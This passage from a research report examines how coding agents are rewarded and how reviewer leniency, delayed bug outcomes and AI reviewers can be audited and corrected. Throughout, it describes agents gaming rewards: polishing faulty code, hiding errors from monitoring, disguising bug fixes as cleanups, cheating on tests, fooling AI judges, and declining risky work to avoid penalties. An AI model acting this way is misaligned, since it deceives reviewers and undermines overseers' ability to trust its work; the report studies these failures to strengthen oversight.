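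A more direct test is possible with public data, because AIDev includes both the 400 repeat reviewers whose approvals rose during 2025 and most of the merged code in these studies. Researchers could compare the changes each reviewer approved early with those approved late, follow both groups for the same length of time, and measure the share that needed a verified fix. If that share rose along with approvals, the reviewers might have become lenient, or the agents might have taken on harder tasks and made more mistakes. If it stayed level or fell, better code or justified trust would be a more likely explanation for the extra approvals, unless people had also stopped looking for faults after the merge.

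## Can later outcomes serve as the reward?

Later outcomes can correct some of what reviewers miss, but they arrive too slowly and too rarely to replace acceptance as the reward in every training step. A delayed-outcome reward depends on what happens after the merge, such as a revert, a bug fix or an incident. It would eventually lower the agent's score for the faulty export in the online shop, even though the reviewer approved it. The most workable approach is probably to train a separate model to predict these outcomes and use its predictions to score new code. No developer appears to have published a coding agent trained on outcomes from the months after its changes were merged.

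### From merge to final reward

A simple design would have five steps:

1. When the agent submits a change, the system records the request, the change, the model version and the probability that version gave to each token it wrote. It also records any lines that people edited before merging.
2. At the merge, the change earns a provisional reward of 1.
3. The system watches every change for the same period, say 90 days.
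4. When somebody reverts code, fixes a bug or reports an incident, the system looks for the merged change that caused the problem.
5. If it finds one, it lowers that change's reward and passes the correction on to training.

The shop's export would earn a reward of 1 when it was merged. Three weeks later, a developer would fix the midnight bug, and the system would trace the bug to the export and apply a correction of −1. The total reward would then be 0, the same as for a rejected change.

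This could do a lot to offset leniency. In the earlier example, a lenient reviewer accepts 90% of correct changes and 50% of faulty ones, and the agent can spend its spare time either checking its work or polishing it. The table adds a correction of −1 for each accepted fault that people find in time.

| Accepted faults found in time | Reward gap between correct and faulty changes | Gain from checking | Gain from polishing |
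|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.015 |

Checking earns more reward than polishing once people find about 18% of the accepted faults, so they don't have to find every fault for the correction to work. But the example assumes that polish doesn't make faults harder to find after the merge, that the system always traces faults to the right change, and that the correction arrives in time to be useful.

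### Which outcome to count

The frequencies for reverts and fixes below come from the AIDev studies in the previous section. The other entries are rough judgments.

| Outcome | Delay | Frequency | Cost of collecting it | How an agent could avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes or rewrites the code | Minutes to months | Common | Low | Put code where people rarely edit |
| Revert | Days to months | 6–15% of merged changes in 90 days | Low | Bundle the change with work people want to keep |
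| Verified bug fix | Days to months | About 4.5% in 30 days | Moderate, since someone must match the fix to its cause | Repair its own bug and call it a cleanup |
| Incident | Minutes to years | Rare | High, since someone must investigate | Hide errors from monitoring tools |

The more serious outcomes are also rarer, which makes them hard to learn from. Suppose a new version of the agent reduces the share of changes that need a fix from 4.5% to 3.5%. A company would need about 6,000 merged changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If incidents fell from 1 in 1,000 changes to 0.8 in 1,000, the company would need about 360,000 from each.

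### One wait, 432 training cycles

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a 90-day wait can span 432 training cycles (90 × 24 / 5). By then, later versions will have replaced the model that wrote the edit, and an update can change only the current version.

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each old reward by a ratio:

probability that the current model would write the edit / probability that the old model gave it

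This corrects for the difference between the two models in principle, but it works badly for long edits. If the current model is 1% less likely to choose each token in a 1,000-token change, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Most old edits would have almost no weight, and the few that had become more likely would dominate the update. Developers can cap the ratio, but that makes the correction inexact. They could instead keep one version in use until its outcomes arrived, but that would allow only about four updates a year.

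Old outcomes still provide valid information about the code. An export that counts midnight orders twice is faulty whichever version of the agent wrote it. A developer can therefore use old outcomes to train a critic, a model that predicts from a change whether it will later need repair. The critic can score the current agent's edits immediately, so the agent still learns from on-policy data. However, the critic learned from older agents' faults and may not recognize new kinds.

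### When silence isn't success

A change may also have no reported faults only because it is too recent for people to have found any. Suppose an agent has 1,000 merged changes, of which 100 are faulty, and people find half of the remaining faults every 45 days.

| Days since merge | Faults found | Faults not yet found | Changes with no known fault | Faulty share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
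| 45 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90 | 75 | 25 | 925 | 2.7% |
| 180 | 94 | 6 | 906 | 0.7% |

If a company labels a change as good when no problem has appeared by day 7, it will mislabel 90 of the 100 faulty changes. If it waits until day 90, it will still mislabel 25. A first week without problems lowers the chance that a change is faulty only from 10% to 9.1%.

Mislabeling also makes new versions look better than old ones. After 90 days, the version in the table has a known fault rate of 7.5%. A new version with twice as many faults would have a known rate of only 2% after its first week.

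If the company knows how long faults take to surface, it can correct the total. The share found by day t is:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/45)

F is 10.2% on day 7 and 75% on day 90. Dividing the number of known faults by F gives an estimated total of about 98 faults on day 7 (10 / 0.102) and 100 on day 90 (75 / 0.75). The early estimate is right on average but unreliable, with a standard error of about 31 faults, compared with 11 on day 90.

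Advertisers have a similar problem, because somebody who clicks on an advertisement may not buy anything until weeks later. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) dealt with purchases that came up to a month late by fitting two models together. One predicts whether the person will ever buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer will take. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the formulas. If p is the chance of an eventual purchase and λ is the rate at which purchases arrive, then:

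likelihood of a purchase after d days = p · λe^(−λd)

probability of no purchase after a days = (1 − p) + p · e^(−λa)

The second formula adds the people who will never buy to those who will buy but haven't yet. The method fits p and λ to all the records, and both can vary with facts about the person or the website. For code, a discovered fault takes the place of a purchase. In the example, p is 10% and λ is 0.0154 per day, so the formula gives a 99% chance that a change has no known fault after a week, as in the table.

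Chapelle's model is slow to fit, so Safari and colleagues proposed a shortcut. They first fit a simple model that assumes any outcome not yet seen will never happen, then use the delay distribution to correct its bias. In the example, the correction amounts to dividing by F.

Both methods assume that almost every purchase happens within a fixed window. In the example, a 90-day window would miss a quarter of the faults, and the window would have to be about 194 days long to catch 95% of them. Some faults may never surface. If the 1,000 changes contained another 50 faults that nobody found, the corrected estimate would still be 100.

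The correction also assumes that the delay before faults surface stays the same. If a new version's faults took twice as long to surface, people would find about 5 in the first week, and the company would estimate 51 faults instead of 100. An agent could therefore roughly halve its apparent fault rate by making its faults harder to find.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) describes a Twitter system that predicts whether users will click on video advertisements. Even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly hurt its performance, so the system immediately trained on each advertisement as "not clicked", then trained on it again as "clicked" if a click came later. The researchers tested several ways to adjust for the false early labels, including importance weights. In a live trial, the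 best methods raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with training without adjustment.

This is close to giving a provisional reward and correcting it later. But Twitter's clicks arrived within about a day, and its model only predicted what users would do. A coding agent writes the code that people later judge, so its old examples become less relevant as the agent changes.

### Learning from early signs

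A company doesn't have to wait for the final outcome if something it can see earlier predicts it. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, split the prediction into two parts:

P(outcome | item) = Σ P(outcome | early sign) × P(early sign | item)

The sum covers every possible early sign. For code, the sign could be whether anybody rewrites part of a change in its first week. Suppose 30% of changes with an early rewrite need a bug fix within 90 days, compared with 5% of the rest. If a new change has a 40% chance of an early rewrite, its chance of needing a fix is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. The company can update its predictions of early rewrites every week. Only the 30% and 5% figures require final outcomes, and the same two figures apply to every change.

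Mann and colleagues prove that without early signs of the outcome, a system's error can grow with the delay multiplied by the number of items, because the system may have to wait out the full delay separately for each new item. With early signs that carry all the relevant information, the error grows with the delay plus the number of items.

The researchers tested the method on about 8,300 GitHub projects. It had to predict whether a project would have at least three commits in the next three weeks, using the number of commits in the first week as the early sign. Partway through, they switched from quiet projects to busy ones. The two-part method adapted about two and a half weeks sooner than one that used only final outcomes.

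The method can fail when the early sign leaves out something important. In simulations, it usually did much worse than waiting for final outcomes when the sign was pure noise, but it still beat waiting in difficult cases when the sign was informative three quarters of the time. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction based on the item itself, which the system learns as final outcomes arrive. With this correction, the method did about as well as waiting in a test where the plain two-part method did worse. For code, such a correction could account for early rewrites being less informative in projects that rewrite everything.

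### Combining several early signs

A company can compare two versions of an agent by combining several early signs into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses an older dataset with both early signs and final outcomes to work out how to weight the early signs from an experiment that is too recent to have final outcomes.

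Suppose that in an A/B test, the new version lowers the share of changes that people rewrite in the first week by 4 percentage points but raises the share that break a build by 1 point. In older data, an early rewrite adds 0.2 to the chance of a later bug fix, and a broken build adds 0.5. The predicted effect on later bug fixes is −4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.3 percentage points, or 3 fewer per 1,000 changes.

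This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- The comparison between versions is fair, as it is when the company assigns users at random.
- The early signs capture everything through which the version affects the final outcome. A version that writes more midnight bugs, with no effect on the first week, would violate this assumption.
- The early signs predict final outcomes in the same way in both sets of data. This may fail if the older data come from an agent with different habits.

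Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site and predicted them using data from three others. Employment during the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The gain in precision depends on the assumptions being right, and the researchers caution that people may reasonably question the second assumption in any new setting.

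Rewarding an agent for early signs that merely correlate with success can make later outcomes worse. For example, careful teams may rewrite more of an agent's code in the first week and also have fewer bugs later. In a simple analysis, early rewrites would then appear to prevent bugs, and an agent rewarded for them could score well by writing code that needed rewriting. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this kind of hidden common cause can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the short-term measure but harms the long-term outcome.

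Some evidence suggests that weighting the signs properly is worth the effort. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

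### Simulating the outcome

The developer could also simulate what happens next and ask for feedback afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary training on feedback, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the new method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer rated the chatbot after choosing whether to buy and seeing a simulation of whether the product met their needs.

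A language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes during training. The researchers measured customers' true outcomes on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. In one experiment, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true score of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18. Using a much smaller model to simulate the outcomes still gave a true score of 0.12.

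The researchers then tried two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People in the study could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can change what a model learns, although they chose from fixed questions and read prewritten replies.

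The method works because the simulated outcome depends on whether the product has the feature, not on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating can't improve the result. This is harder to achieve in code review, because the outcome depends on the code the agent wrote. If a language model predicts the outcome by reading the pull request, polished code and a confident description may mislead it just as they mislead a reviewer.

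Running the code avoids much of this problem. The online shop could generate several months of invented orders, run the export and check that every order appeared exactly once. If some of those orders were placed exactly at midnight, the reviewer would see the bug before approving the change. But somebody has to think to include midnight orders, and a simulation can't reproduce everything that real users will do.

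### What coding-agent developers use so far

Published systems use outcomes that arrive within hours or days. Jackson and colleagues, for example, measure whether Composer's edits persist, and the OpenHands critics described earlier were not trained on anything that happened after the merge.

Alibaba's Qwen team trains on users' reactions to its coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team's report, argues that these reactions are the most faithful signal available because users know what they wanted and see whether the result is useful. Training on them improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. This supports using feedback from later in a conversation, but users can react only to faults they notice.

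*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to the five-step design, on a smaller scale. If a developer gives no explicit feedback, the system can turn a later resolution into a reward by linking it to an earlier event in its log. It doesn't learn from outcomes it can't match to an event, and it checks that it hasn't already counted the same outcome. But the reward updates the agent's memory system, not the model that writes the code.

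### How later outcomes can mislead

Code can survive because it needs no edits or because people are afraid to edit it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether people would modify agent code than the code itself was. An agent rewarded for survival might get more reward by choosing where to put its code than by improving it. For example, it could copy a shared function into a new file instead of changing the original. Tangled code can also discourage edits, and the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote less readable programs after it was trained on a weak check. Counting only bug fixes against the agent would help, since it would no longer lose reward for harmless edits, but people may also avoid fixing bugs in tangled code.

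Lenient reviewers may also be lenient maintainers, which would weaken the correction. In the first table of this section, polishing regains its advantage when people find fewer than about 18% of the accepted faults in time. User reports and automatic monitoring don't depend on reviewers, so they offer some protection, but mainly against faults that cause visible trouble.

It is often hard to identify which commit caused a bug. SZZ, a standard method, takes the lines that a bug fix changed and finds the commit that introduced them. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which changing how the software compares two versions of a file altered SZZ's answer for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Other research they cite found that a third of bug reports were misclassified. A bug can also consist of missing code, which leaves no line to trace, or come from two changes that each work alone but fail together.

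A crude matching rule that penalized the agent for every later bug fix in the same files would be much worse. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues described earlier, it would have been wrong about four times in five. It would also have discouraged the agent from working on busy files, where fixes are common regardless of who wrote the code.

Agents may also be able to influence the blame. If an agent repairs its own bug and describes the repair as a cleanup, a system that searches for words such as "fix" will miss it. A language model that reads the change itself would be harder to mislead. Rahman and colleagues also found that people made most of the later modifications to agent code, which limits how much an agent could hide. Agents could hide more if companies give them more of the maintenance.

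Large penalties can also make an agent avoid useful work. Suppose a merged change earns 1, and a discovered fault subtracts 4. A documentation change with a 2% chance of a discovered fault earns 0.92 on average. A difficult repair to the payment system, with a 30% chance, earns −0.2. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent does better by declining the repair, even if nobody else could do it more safely. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits came from a similar flaw.

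Comparing several attempts at the same task would stop the agent from gaining reward just because a task was easy. But an attempt that does nothing would still score higher than the repair. The developer would also have to penalize unfinished work or use a smaller correction, such as −1, which never brings a merged change's score below 0.

### When a short-term measure can stand in

Companies often make good decisions from short experiments. *Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop with 26 experts, reports broad agreement that effects rarely reverse direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more experiments probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

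But reversals are more common when a change affects quality. In one experiment, Facebook turned off some quality measures in its ranking system, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. Polished but faulty code is more like clickbait than like a typical change to a website. Some faults in code may also take longer than two months to appear.

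Training is more likely than an occasional experiment to make a short-term measure unreliable, because it repeatedly favors whatever raises the measure. In the workshop's example, a company notices that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60.

The same could happen with code. Suppose that out of 1,000 merged changes, 50 have faults that people notice in the first week and 50 have faults that surface later. Training on first-week feedback reduces the first group to 10 but leaves the second at 50. If the company assumes that the two groups are still equal, it will expect 20 faulty changes in total when there are 60, so the code will have improved by much less than the company thinks. If the training also pushed the agent toward faults that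 are harder to notice, and the second group grew to 100, the code would be worse than before even though first-week feedback still showed an 80% improvement.

Tests have the same weakness. The Qwen team found that its model passed the tests in 72% of attempts where it looked up an existing solution, compared with 60% of all attempts, so the tests were rewarding a shortcut. After the team filtered out unsuitable tasks and monitored how the model reached its answers, the share of problems it solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep updating the checks.

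A short-term measure is therefore most reliable when the agent's faults resemble those in the data used to choose the measure, and when the agent hasn't since been trained heavily on it. To check whether the measure still works, a company has to follow some changes for the full period. It could randomly assign teams to two agents, one trained on the short-term measure and one trained without it, and compare verified bug fixes after 90 days. Both agents could keep receiving updates, and the experiment would then test the training method rather than any single version. The company would also need to look for faults equally carefully in both groups, or the agent whose faults were harder to find would appear better.

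## How can reviewer drift be measured and corrected?

A company can measure reviewer drift by regularly giving its reviewers changes whose quality it already knows. It can use the results to correct an overall acceptance rate fairly well, as long as reviewers still catch most faults. But the results don't show which of the accepted changes are faulty, so an agent that learns from acceptance also needs signals that don't depend on its reviewers.

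### An audit with known answers

Anthropic ran a simple audit of this kind with 1,053 people, slipping one dangerous command in among ordinary permission prompts. For pull requests, a company would mix faulty and sound changes into the normal review queue. The share of faulty changes that reviewers accept estimates a0, and the share of sound changes they accept estimates a1. The sound changes are necessary because a reviewer could score perfectly on the faulty ones by rejecting everything.

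The faulty changes can come from the company's own history. The online shop could send its original export, with the midnight bug still in it, to a reviewer who has never seen it. The sound changes can be old ones that people have used heavily for a long time without finding a fault.

Reviewers should know that audits take place but not which changes are part of one. An audit change needs a description and test results that look ordinary, because reviewers who recognize it will probably check it more carefully than usual and make a0 look too low. The company's software should block audit changes from merging whatever the reviewer decides, and keep reviewers' decisions on them out of the agent's training data.

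a0 can rise because the reviewers have changed or because the agent's faults have become harder to find. Gupta and Joshi describe an unchanged automatic checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A company can separate the two causes with two sets of faulty changes. It draws one set at random each period from a fixed pool of old faults, so a higher a0 on that set means the reviewers have changed. The other set comes from the current agent's recent work. If a0 rises only on that set, the agent's faults have become harder to find, as happened for the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

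An audit with 100 faulty changes per period can detect large shifts. If reviewers accept 20 of 100 in January and 50 of 100 in June, the 30-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. (All margins in this section are for 95% confidence.) A rise from 20% to 30% could be chance, and the company would need about 290 faulty changes per period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

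Telling reviewers which faults they missed could also make them more careful. In the earlier feedback loop, a0 settled at 34% when half of the accepted faults stayed hidden. If the company adds ten faulty changes to every 100 ordinary ones and tells reviewers which of those ten they accepted, a0 settles at about 22%. The audit then changes the behavior it measures, so its results don't apply to teams the company doesn't audit.

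### Correcting the acceptance rate

In the earlier formula for the acceptance rate, A = g · a1 + (1 − g) · a0, g is the share of correct changes. Subtracting a0 from both sides leaves A − a0 = g(a1 − a0), so:

g = (A − a0) / (a1 − a0)

With the lenient reviewer, A is 74%, a0 is 50% and a1 is 90%. The formula gives 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%, which is the true share. If the company still used January's a0 of 20%, it would get 77% and conclude that the agent had improved.

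*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that it still works if the share of correct answers differs between the audit and normal use, provided a0 and a1 stay the same. A company can therefore audit equal numbers of faulty and sound changes even if most of its agent's work is sound.

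Lee and colleagues also give the uncertainty. For n ordinary changes and an audit of m0 faulty and m1 sound ones, the variance of the estimate is:

[ A(1 − A)/n + (1 − g)² · a0(1 − a0)/m0 + g² · a1(1 − a1)/m1 ] / (a1 − a0)²

Because the squared gap is in the denominator, halving the gap doubles the effect of each numerator error on the estimate of g. In the lenient case, an audit of 100 faulty changes puts a0 between about 40% and 60%. Even if the company knew A and a1 exactly, g could be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The table includes the errors in A, a0 and a1, for 1,000 ordinary changes and an audit of 100 faulty and 100 sound ones. In every row, g is 60% and a1 is 90%.

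| a0 | Gap a1 − a0 | Acceptance rate | Margin of error for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 62% | ±8 points |
| 50% | 0.4 | 74% | ±15 points |
| 70% | 0.2 | 82% | ±28 points |
| 80% | 0.1 | 86% | ±52 points |

By the last row the correction is useless. A very small audit can even give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to an AI judge of product recommendations. For one catalog, which had only three known negative examples, three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

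Inspecting real changes can give a more accurate estimate of g than correcting the acceptance rate. If experts check 200 randomly chosen changes by the agent and find every fault, they can estimate g to within about 7 points, less than half the margin for the lenient reviewer. They can also compare their findings with the reviewers' decisions to estimate a0 and a1. But thorough inspection is expensive, and the experts may also miss the midnight bug, whereas in the audit the company already knows about it.

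*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines PPI++, a method that starts from the experts' result and uses the acceptance rate only to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose the experts find that 58% of the sampled changes are correct. Reviewers had accepted 72% of the sample and 74% of all changes, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. With a weight of 0.5 on the difference, the estimate is 58 + 0.5 × (74 − 72), or 59%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the gap was small.

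Fiedler mainly warns against using one audit to compare two models. In the earlier A/B test, 60% of the first version's changes were correct and its faulty ones were polished, while 70% of the second version's were correct and its faulty ones weren't polished. Lenient reviewers accepted 80% of the first version's changes and 78% of the second's. If the company corrects both rates with an a0 of 50%, it gets 75% and 70%, so the worse version still scores higher. The polished faults had an a0 of 65%, and using that figure for the first version gives the correct 60%. Fiedler found a similar reversal on real data. One AI judge had a gap of only 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with high apparent confidence.

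### Why a corrected average doesn't fix the reward

A developer could apply the formula to each reward instead of to the average. If r is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the corrected reward is (r − a0) / (a1 − a0). With the lenient reviewer, an acceptance earns +1.25 and a rejection −1.25. On average, a correct change then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, the same as with a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

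But each faulty change that the reviewer accepts still earns 1.25, the same as an accepted correct one. About 27% of the changes this reviewer accepts are faulty, and the formula does not identify them.

The correction also still leaves the agent with more reward for polishing its work than for checking it. It multiplies every difference in reward by 2.5, so checking now adds 0.10 to the reward instead of 0.04, and polishing adds 0.15 instead of 0.06.

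The experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey fit this analysis. Corrections of this general kind improved results by up to 6.7 points on mathematics problems when a checker's mistakes were close to random. They failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave them the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections on errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as those caused by polish.

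### Estimating each reviewer's accuracy

A reviewer's own a0, the share of faulty changes they accept, is a better guide to the quality of a change they accepted than the team's average a0. But if ten reviewers split an audit of 100 faulty changes evenly, each reviews only ten, and the margin of error for one reviewer's a0 can be about 30 percentage points.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to code review, it works like this:

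1. Guess the chance that each change is correct from the share of reviewers who accepted it.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each reviewer's a0 and a1.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the chance that each change is correct, so that accurate reviewers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses the odds that a change is correct. If 60% of changes are correct, the odds before any review are 1.5 to 1. An acceptance multiplies them by a1/a0, which is 4.5 for the strict reviewer and 1.8 for the lenient one. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − a1)/(1 − a0), which is 0.125 for the strict reviewer and 0.2 for the lenient one.

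| Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Chance the change is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 92% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 57% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 25% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 4% |

A simple vote would treat the two middle rows as ties.

This method needs several reviewers for at least some of the changes, and many agent pull requests have one or none. It also assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. If everyone on the team overlooks midnight bugs, their agreement will make them all look accurate. Adding the audit's known answers to the data reduces that danger, though only for the kinds of fault the audit contains. The company also has to estimate each reviewer's rates separately for each period, or a reviewer who was strict in January will keep a good score after becoming lenient in June.

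### What review teams can do

Yu and colleagues recommend three precautions for teams that review agent code, but did not test them. One is to rotate reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of an agent's pull requests. This could help if people relax as they get used to an agent. But rotation gives the whole team experience with the agent, so everyone may still relax, only more slowly. It also sends some changes to people who know the code less well. A company could test whether rotation helps by rotating reviewers in randomly chosen teams and comparing a0 between those teams and the others in the next few audits.

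They also suggest a second inspection when one reviewer approves many changes in a row. The trigger would have to depend on how good the agent is. A strict reviewer who accepts 62% of changes will approve ten in a row less than 1% of the time. If the agent improves until 95% of its changes are correct, the same reviewer will approve ten in a row 23% of the time without having become more lenient. Reviewers could also avoid the inspection by asking for a trivial edit to break the run, so the team should inspect some approvals at random as well.

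The third suggestion is a dashboard that shows reviewers their own approval trend beside the defects later found in code they approved. Few reviewers would have enough data for this, since those in the study had a median of 17 reviews. Even if people merged all 17 changes, the 4.5% rate of verified fixes found by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would give less than one defect per reviewer. Recent approvals also look better than old ones because their defects have had less time to surface. A team-wide dashboard that compares changes of the same age would be more informative.

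Some experimental evidence supports keeping changes small. Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of code and found that developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when it was complex. They did not test splitting one large change into several small ones. Splitting can also make some faults harder to catch, because a fault in how two parts work together may not be visible in either part.

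A second reviewer who can't see the first one's decision could help considerably, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If two lenient reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, the acceptance rate for faulty changes (a0) falls from 50% to 25% and the rate for correct changes (a1) falls from 90% to 81%, so the gap widens from 40 to 56 percentage points. If the second reviewer instead accepts 80% of the faulty changes that the first one accepted, a0 falls only to 40%. With a1 still at 81%, the gap is then 41 points. METR's re-review of merged human patches shows that a second reviewer often disagrees with the first, but it doesn't show how many more faults the second one catches.

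### Tests written separately from the code

Fatigue doesn't affect tests, and a company can keep some of them hidden from both the agent and the reviewers. But existing tests miss many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. Having a language model write better tests doesn't easily solve this, because in the same audit 61.9% of the model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

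Better tests can still find many faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a strengthened set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Some of the strengthened tests demand more than the original issue asked for, so some of the rejected patches are probably acceptable.

### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

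In November 2026, Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a known-answer audit of AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed only 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, mostly because the latter failed the strengthened tests. The reviewers could read the project, run code and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

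| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

Even the best setting had a gap of only about 0.49, not much better than the lenient human in our example. These cases were hard because the tests had already removed the obvious failures, but they are also where a company most needs a second opinion. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83% are correct before review, and the share rises to 91% among those that Opus approves at medium effort. A review at that setting cost about nine cents, so it may well be worth paying for.

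The labels are uncertain, which may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the issue didn't require the behavior the failing test checked. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. The researchers also changed 11 labels after the reviews were complete, though they rechecked all 90 labels under written rules.

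In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the AI reviewer named the defect in its comments. It may have classified the defect as not requiring a fix. A company could therefore have a person check any approved patch if the reviewer's comments describe a functional problem.

People then have to sort good objections from bad ones. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by AI agents in 341 Python projects and found that developers acted on about 70%. In 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had made the design choice on purpose. The 70% figure is a risky measure of the AI reviewer's accuracy because it mostly counts how often people marked a comment as resolved, which they can also do carelessly.

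Giving human reviewers an AI assistant may not fix leniency either. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose a review process in which AI agents do much of the inspection and people control the key decisions. They haven't tested it, and they cite research in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but found no more of the serious defects.

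### Do AI reviewers drift or share the agent's blind spots?

An AI reviewer whose model never changes won't become careless through habit. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, all 20 verdicts stayed the same, although a sample that small can't rule out a change in up to about one verdict in six. The reviewer's a0 can still rise if the supplier updates the model or if the agent starts to produce faults the reviewer can't detect. An AI reviewer retrained on human merge decisions could also pick up the humans' leniency.

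If the AI reviewer's verdict is part of the reward, the agent may learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a model against an AI judge on mathematics problems. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model had found that the judge accepted empty answers. The researchers then trained the judge to resist the tricks they had found. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found short pieces of text that made the improved judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

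Using several AI reviewers helps less than it might seem to, because they often make the same mistakes. At the settings that Shen and colleagues compared most closely, Opus accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, they would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they shared 21. Requiring approval from both would therefore give an a0 of 38%, rather than the 24% expected if their mistakes were independent. Both models come from one company, but the problem is probably wider. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

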